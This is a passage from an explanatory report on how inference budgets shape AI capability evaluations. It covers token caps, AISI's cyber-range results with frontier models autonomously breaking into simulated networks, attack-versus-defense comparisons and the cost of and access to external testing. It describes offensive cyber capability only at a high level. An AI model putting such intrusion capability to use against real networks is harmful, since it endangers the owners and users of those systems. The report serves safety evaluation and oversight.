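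DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much more, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, when the researchers let it choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer answers to the same questions. There was no such drop when they asked for particular amounts of reasoning. Long reasoning may therefore have been a result of R1's difficulty with a question rather than the cause. The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both versions of the test.

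These tasks are unusual, and the reasoning ran to thousands of tokens rather than millions. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning on a version of the counting task that included distracting computer code, at least when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found the problem on ordinary benchmarks as well. They cut off each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer at that point. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the model VL-Rethinker got 73.0% right when it reasoned to the end. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer, so on 11.9% of the questions it reached a correct answer and then changed to a wrong one.

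A user would have to know the answer already to stop a model at exactly the right moment. Some early answers may also have been lucky guesses, but the researchers argue that this isn't the main explanation, because models lost correct answers on 24% of free-form questions and only 11% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Most of the tests used openly available models that work with images, but they found the same problem in text-only models.

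McFadyen and colleagues' scoring rule does not capture losses of this kind, because a correct submission counts even if the agent later replaces it. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct solution kept it. The overall pattern of gains from larger budgets was the same under all these rules.

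Agents' scores can also fall over long runs. Li, Ming and colleagues made five models keep working on General AgentBench tasks until the history of the run reached a set length. Scores generally rose at first and then leveled off or fell, though some fell from the start. On search tasks, for example, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B improved until the history reached 112,000 tokens, but had no measurable gain at 128,000.

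Part of the decline was random, because the agent restarted each task at every length and could by chance fail one it had solved before. Agents also lost correct answers as their histories grew. Having agents summarize their progress, tested with two models, did not prevent scores from leveling off or declining. These results are compatible with the rising curves in the AISI study, because a longer run can give an agent more chances both to find the answer and to abandon it.

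### Does it matter whether an agent can check its work?

AISI explains the differences between benchmarks by saying that more compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code, and should help little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent that can recognize a failed attempt can discard it and try something else, while one that cannot has no good way to choose between its answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra compute works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

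FrontierMath and HealthBench fit this account well. An agent can test much of its mathematics by running code, but has no comparable way to test medical advice. If the account is right, oracle feedback should matter most to agents that cannot check their own answers. On HLE, where agents had no tools, feedback raised the gain from 8.3 to 15.5 points. On the three benchmarks where agents could run code, it changed the gain by about half a point or less.

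Other results fit this pattern less well. HLE scores rose by 8.3 points even without feedback or tools, so external checks are not essential. On HealthBench, agents with feedback learned how many points each answer had earned, but they gained only 0.5 points beyond the typical budget, compared with 0.1 without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may depend more on what a model already knows, or that the scaffold or the grading may explain the small gain. Agents also gained little on SWE-Bench Pro, even though they can run code there. However, their typical budget was already large, and running the code does not guarantee that a solution will pass the tests that decide the score.

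Li, Ming and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having GPT-5 check the work of two weaker models, which then revised it. Scores were higher, especially on coding, but they still leveled off or fell as the runs grew longer. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because GPT-5 was an unreliable checker that sometimes rejected correct solutions.

Task length could explain some of the same differences. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A short medical question may require too little work for a large budget to be useful. None of the five benchmarks combines long tasks with no means of checking, so the study cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of length.

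## What have the cyber evaluations shown?

Larger inference budgets generally improved results in the cyber tests that evaluators published between March and December 2026. This is expected, because many cyber tasks are long and an agent can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. Recent models' scores on attack tasks tended to keep rising up to the largest budgets tried, unless a model already solved nearly everything. In the one study that also covered defensive work, gains on that work were smaller, though weaknesses in the defensive test could explain part of the difference.

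### The AISI–Irregular study

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reported results on a subset of their own private cyber tasks. They tested frontier models released before and during November 2025. AISI capped each run at 50 million tokens and used compaction, while Irregular capped each run at 1,000 turns and used a similar technique.

Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. The gains on AISI's tasks were roughly log-linear. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the tested models could solve them. In July, AISI reported that the latest models scored higher still with 100 million tokens or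 more.

Irregular's results are a useful check because Irregular used different tasks and a different kind of cap. Both sets of curves keep rising for newer models, but they cannot be combined because turns do not convert easily into tokens. Irregular had also seen success on its hard tasks rise from near zero to roughly 60%, which reflects better models as well as any effect of the budget.

AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that some of the gain came from the models themselves. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that models saw the solutions in training, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

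### The Last Ones

CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas The Last Ones tests a whole 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of the range in April 2026. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

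No model that AISI tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have had a completion rate of zero. The average number of steps completed is more informative at low budgets because it includes partial progress. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound.

Ten runs cannot measure a completion rate precisely. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same chance of success, a gap as large as 3 completions against 6 would appear about 37% of the time, by a standard statistical test. Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, provides better evidence of improvement. It focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had got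 stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI had not taken its failure as proof that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

The curves for older models are less certain at high budgets. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million. A change in their curves beyond 10 million tokens could therefore come partly from the smaller sample.

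The Last Ones is also easier than a real network because it has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not tell from this test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In the same evaluation, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per run on practitioner and expert CTF tasks, compared with 2.5 million on easier ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

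### How the budget changes the time horizon

A token cap also affects estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing. Under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI derived a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. Both figures exclude Mythos Preview.

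AISI keeps the cap low so that models fail often enough for it to calculate a time horizon, and uses the same cap throughout so that older and newer models can be compared. Its task suite had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

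In July, AISI used the number of tokens spent in each successful run to estimate horizons at larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent frontier model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The same increase lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizons six or seven times as long. AISI found that the tokens a task needs rise roughly in proportion to the time it takes a human, so one might expect a larger gain. Either agents also failed long tasks for other reasons, or the suite had too few long tasks to show the full gain.

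The 14-hour estimate is rough. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI last described it, so unless AISI had since added longer tasks, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. AISI used a penalized fit, which can give a finite horizon even when a model almost never fails, but the result then depends partly on the penalty.

The task lengths are uncertain too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. At 2.5 million tokens, the frontier horizon was only about 2 hours even though Mythos Preview never failed the six longest tasks, presumably because models still failed some shorter ones.

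Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a larger token budget raises the estimated pace of progress. For models released in the year before the July analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the lower budget, for example, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one, growing 28-fold over a year instead of eightfold.

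The estimated doubling time seems to depend more on the token budget than on which models are included. When AISI removed any single model from the data behind its 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Neither budget gives a single correct rate of progress, because the lower cap measures what successive models can do with a small, fixed number of tokens, while the higher cap comes closer to measuring what they can do when someone is willing to spend more.

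### Does extra compute help attackers more than defenders?

AISI's tests measure attack, but companies also use agents to investigate security incidents. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared the two kinds of work. It tested attack with Cybench, a set of 39 CTFs from public competitions, and defense with version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public competition from the software company Splunk. The SOC, or security operations center, is the team that monitors an organization's systems. In BOTS, the agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks, and it loses points if it needs hints.

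Each model ran every task three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. The cap covered the model's tokens and, in BOTS, paid services such as web searches. Agents had no information about how much money they had left. To measure the effect of the budget, the researchers worked out from the finished runs what each model would have scored with a cap of $0.80.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 → full budget | Gain (points) | Defense score, $0.80 → full budget | Gain (points) |
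|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro could not have shown a gain on attack, because its spending cap on those runs was only $0.75. The other three models gained an average of 10.6 points on attack and 3.2 on defense, though GPT-5.5 gained more on defense than on attack.

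Some of the gap comes from how much each model had left to gain. With $0.80, Opus 4.8 already had more than 91% of the defense points, and GPT-5.5 had solved more than 91% of the attack tasks. The extra budget recovered roughly 30% to 43% of the points still missing at $0.80 on attack, and 0% to 30% on defense. By this measure, the gains are still larger on attack, but the difference is smaller and depends heavily on DeepSeek v4 Flash.

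The researchers also tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on defense with the cap doubled to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, which could easily be chance. Its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so the agent was not using the larger allowance. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 runs, compared with 8 at the lower cap. The experiment therefore did little to test whether more work would have improved the agent's answers.

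Some models could also answer many of the questions without investigating. BOTS version 1 has been public since 2017, and its questions and answers may be in models' training data. When the researchers gave the models only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. An agent that already knows an answer gains nothing from a longer search, so the defense curves may be flat partly because the models remembered answers.

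Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents used the extra spending. On attack tasks, agents used it to explore further and recover from false starts, but on defense tasks they often ran more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. Opus 4.8 had the highest defense score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored about 21 points lower.

Making many tool calls worked better on attack tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per Cybench run, about seven times as many as GPT-5.5, and was still solving additional tasks after more than 800 calls. Because its tokens are cheap, its full test cost $48.88, not much more than GPT-5.5's $42.47. A limit on turns or tool calls would have disadvantaged it much more than a limit on spending.

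Safeguards distorted some of the attack scores, because a model that refuses to start a task scores zero at any budget. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench run, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. Sol scored 87.2% in a later test, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. The researchers did not attribute the whole change to verification, since other conditions may have changed between the tests.

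The study's budgets were also small. Its usual cap of $2.10 per run was a fortieth of the roughly $85 that AISI paid for a long run on a cyber range with Claude Opus. Its results therefore provide little evidence on whether defensive agents would benefit from tens of millions of tokens.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

A model can also make attacks cheaper by needing fewer tokens. But in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, successful runs with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, were substantially cheaper than those with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models had the same price per token.

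Irregular gave no dollar figures, and the saving to a user would depend on the models' prices. Counting only successful runs also leaves out the money spent on failures. Since GPT-6 Astra failed less often, its cost per success probably fell too, unless its failed runs were much more expensive.

Irregular, working with OpenAI, compared the two models on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage operation from start to finish. The Atomic Challenges are narrower tasks in three areas.

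| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Across all of FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they did not match GPT-5.6 Sol's results well, since it did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on the two older kinds of narrow task, so they can no longer show whether a later model is better.

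GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Irregular did not report any token or turn limits for these tests, so readers cannot tell how many of the failed runs ended because they reached a limit. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

### Zero Energy

AISI reported in December 2026 that two models had broken into the simulated company network in Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. Security specialists reviewed the design, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

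Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median cost of a solution | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 | 42.6 hours |
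| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Judging by the medians, both models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. At the median prices, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $5,100 with GPT-6 Astra.

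GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in every completed run and differed only in cost and time. A tighter time limit could have changed that result. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 solutions took 42.6 hours or longer, so with a 40-hour limit AISI would have recorded at most five successes for it, and it would have looked far less reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

The limits that AISI did set matter most for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its score of zero is a lower bound. For the Astra models, the range is now too easy to show what a larger budget would add. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about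 5% of the time.

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what they will do for an ordinary user. Those safeguards make a considerable difference. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, that gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

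A setup error made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models started with more access to internal systems, though still without login details, much like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. This may have shortened the runs and lowered their cost, so $168 is not a reliable price for breaking into such a network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

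## Are evaluations getting more expensive, and who can still run them?

Testing the best models is getting more expensive because the tasks that still challenge them keep getting longer, although repeating an old test is getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved Zero Energy at less than half GPT-6 Astra's cost, but finding either model's limits will take a harder and probably more expensive test. Academic groups often lack the money for such tests, while outside evaluators of unreleased models tend to run short of time and access before money.

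### Longer tasks need more tokens

The relationship that AISI found between the human time for a task and the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it is roughly a power law,

$$T = k\,h^{b},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the human time in hours, $k$ is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and the exponent $b$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If $b$ is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If $b$ is 0.7, it needs $10^{0.7}$, or about five times as many.

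These are the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so the work itself seems to require some minimum number, and wasteful agents cannot be the whole explanation. An evaluator has to allow more than that minimum because other successful runs use more.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions. The rise to billions is steeper than the power law. A 40-hour working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with an exponent of 1 it needs only 40 times as many tokens. If a week of work needed a billion tokens, an hour-long task would need 25 million and a one-minute task about 400,000. With an exponent of 0.7, the one-minute task would need more than 4 million, which contradicts the rule. Billions of tokens is therefore plausible only near the top of the exponent range. A week of work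 is also much longer than the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite.

AISI cautions that tasks vary widely around the trend, which it has tested only in cyber and software work. More efficient models could also lower the minimum.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, provides more direct evidence on week-long tasks. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden from the agent. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, while MirrorCode's original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, with a different budget for the largest programs. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

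Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so a 19-day run would no longer be allowed. It uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, with three runs per task, for a total of 90 runs per model. If every run cost as much as the gotree one, testing one model would cost about $22,600, more than six times as much as the 355 CTF runs in the earlier example.

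The original programs are open source, so models may have seen them in training, and a model that has memorized a program might need fewer tokens to rebuild it. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains most of the results. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to have memorized.

### Longer tasks or more compute for the same task

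Spending per run can rise because agents take on longer tasks, or because they use more compute on tasks of the same length. Comparing the agent's cost with a human's helps distinguish the two. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour. If one agent does an hour of the specialist's work for $5 and its successor does ten hours of it for $50, spending has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs 5% of what the specialist would. If the successor instead spends $50 on a one-hour task that the first agent failed, it costs half as much as the specialist, and another tenfold increase would bring its cost to five times the specialist's.

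Agents can therefore keep progressing to longer tasks for a long time without becoming uneconomical, but progress that depends on ever more compute for the same task loses its commercial value once a human is cheaper. Safety testers can take less reassurance from that limit, because an attacker who cannot hire a specialist might pay more for an agent than a specialist would charge.

The distinction also affects how much an evaluator can save. If an agent spends a lot on a short task, a better scaffold or a more efficient model might remove much of the cost. If the task is long, much of the spending may be unavoidable. The gotree run seems to be a long task. Assuming a 40-hour week, it would take a human between 80 and 680 hours, so Opus 4.7's $251 works out to between $0.37 and $3.14 per human hour.

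Most benchmarks mix short and long tasks. AISI suggests that scores climb smoothly as the inference budget grows partly because each increase brings another group of longer tasks within reach, but extra attempts at short tasks could produce a similar curve. Distinguishing these explanations requires results for individual tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a human.

### Why frontier tests cost more while prices fall

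The price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by an Epoch AI researcher (Cottier, 2025). Cottier was unsure whether such rapid declines would last.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives more recent figures. It tracks the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its costs combine the price per token with the number of tokens used, so they include gains in token efficiency. The median decline in cost was 73-fold per year, compared with 50-fold in Epoch AI's estimates.

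His result depends heavily on the method. An average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates was 32,000-fold, mainly because one of the scores included OpenAI's o1, which was extremely expensive to run. Without that score, the weighted average was 27-fold. Costs are clearly falling fast, but a forecast based on a particular rate could be badly wrong.

These declines mostly benefit people who can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. But an evaluator who has to test a new frontier model pays that model's price, which may be higher than its predecessor's, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview.

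The evaluator does gain if the new model needs fewer tokens. A 75% reduction in tokens, like the one between the oldest and newest models on AISI's CTFs, would cancel out a fourfold increase from longer tasks.

Whether efficiency can keep up depends on how quickly the tasks have to lengthen. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and a test would need tasks almost six times as long to stay equally hard for the best model. If token use scales with task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, those tasks would take about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens, before any improvement in efficiency.

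Testing the best models can become more expensive even as reaching a given score becomes cheaper. Suppose that last year's frontier test cost $10,000. Reaching the same score this year would cost about $1,100 if prices fell 9-fold, or $11 if they fell 900-fold. Testing this year's best model on suitably longer tasks would cost $35,000 to $59,000 at the same price per token, or $17,000 to $29,000 if that model needed half as many tokens for any given task.

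Models can also benefit from larger budgets than before. On most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time. An evaluator who wants to see where a new model stops improving may therefore need a higher token cap than last year, even on the same tasks.

Cottier guessed that thorough, timely testing of frontier models could cost millions of dollars per year. He argues for paying this because abilities that are expensive today soon become affordable to many more people. For example, an ability that costs $1,000 per use today would cost $20 in a year if prices fell 50-fold. Evaluators who wait for the lower price may discover the ability at about the same time as everyone else.

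### How far can evaluators cut the cost?

Using fewer tasks saves less on agent benchmarks than it did on older ones. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the compute for one large set of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

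The best comparable method for agents reduces the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that agents have solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, since those are the most useful for ranking models. It is a poor fit for safety tests because it drops the tasks that agents have almost never solved, which are the tasks most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability.

The same survey recommends sharing results. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish little more than a score. If they released full records in a common format, others could reuse them and spend their money on new questions. But sharing can't help the first group to test a new model, because no earlier records exist.

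### Does money, time or access run out first?

Academic groups are often limited by money. PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers, costs about $9,500 for one model, including grading. The survey estimates that a study with three runs for each of six models would cost more than $150,000. These groups can usually buy access to released models but may not be able to afford enough runs for a reliable result.

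The survey puts government safety institutes in the same position, but AISI's published costs make that less convincing. A dozen runs on the Zero Energy range cost about $5,100 with GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive of the two models that solved it. That is much less than the pay of the people who created the range.

Building new tests can be expensive in other ways too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a well-known cyber benchmark, using serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had tested a model.

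Some people who test models before release told Axios that they had only days to study a model, where they once had weeks. Testers also said that researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Axios does not say how many testers it spoke to, so its account does not show how common these problems are.

A usage limit can delay an evaluation that the tester can easily afford. Five runs at each of 71 CTFs would use about 4.4 billion tokens if runs averaged 12.4 million tokens, as in the earlier example with a 50-million-token cap. At $0.85 per million tokens, the rate for AISI's long runs with Claude Opus, they would cost about $3,700. Under a hypothetical limit of 500,000 tokens per minute, the test would take six days, or twelve if another tester used half of the allowance.

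Spending more money cannot speed up a single long run much either. GPT-6 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and the longest MirrorCode run that Epoch AI describes took 19 days. An evaluator with only a few days could start many copies of such a test at once, but none of them might finish in time.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing windows, limited access and costly benchmarks all seem to follow from a deeper problem, which is that companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This explains the time and usage limits well, since a developer could relax them. It explains the cost of benchmarks less well, because EquiStamp would have to pay for undisclosed flaws no matter how cooperative the developer was.

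An evaluator can have enough tokens and still depend on developers, as METR does. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens. It lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

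### What the autumn 2026 agreements changed

In June 2026, METR (2026) still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it conducted under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

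There had already been exceptions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

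Embedded evaluation arrangements give evaluators much more time. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Four months would be enough for a 19-day run and several repeats.

Evaluators can also test models earlier in development, which adds to the cost. OpenAI will let METR sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement-learning run, where training rewards a model for successful behavior. If a test costs $5,000 on a finished model, running it on ten checkpoints costs about $50,000.

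OpenAI will pay much of that cost for evaluations of its own systems. It covers Transluce's computing costs, though Transluce takes no payment for its staff, and it has promised Apollo the tools and compute for independent tests in the first stage of the work. This removes one obstacle but leaves OpenAI in control of compute the evaluators need. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or too little access.

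Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million per year from each, far more than Cottier's estimate for testing, but the money is not only for test runs.

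*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, despite saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code. It therefore has the money to run large tests, but has commercial reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

Developers still control much of the access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has the right to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

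Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, but they still face limits. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove confidential information. Anthropic used that power extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

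The agreements ease the shortages of time and access that testers described to Axios in July, but only for the few organizations involved. OpenAI's agreements focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they do not guarantee enough compute to measure how capable a model becomes with a very large budget. Academic groups without such agreements still have to wait for a model's release and pay for the tokens themselves.

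## How do evaluators tell whether a budget is large enough?

Evaluators cannot prove that a budget is large enough. Their best evidence is a capability curve that levels off while the agents are still working and have tokens left. On some of the hardest agent tests, the curve has not leveled off at any budget tried so far, so evaluators have to judge whether more tokens would reveal enough to justify the cost.

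A budget that is too small makes the model look weaker than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That difference could take the model past a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its developer has promised added safeguards. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would not know. A budget that is too large is a less serious mistake, but it wastes money on agents that continue long after they have gone wrong.

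Choosing a budget used to be easier. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that most of the models it covered stopped improving far below their token limits, so a single score from the flat part of the performance curve was enough. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) describes using such a score as a common approach and notes that it does not work if the curve never levels off.

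### Cost per success

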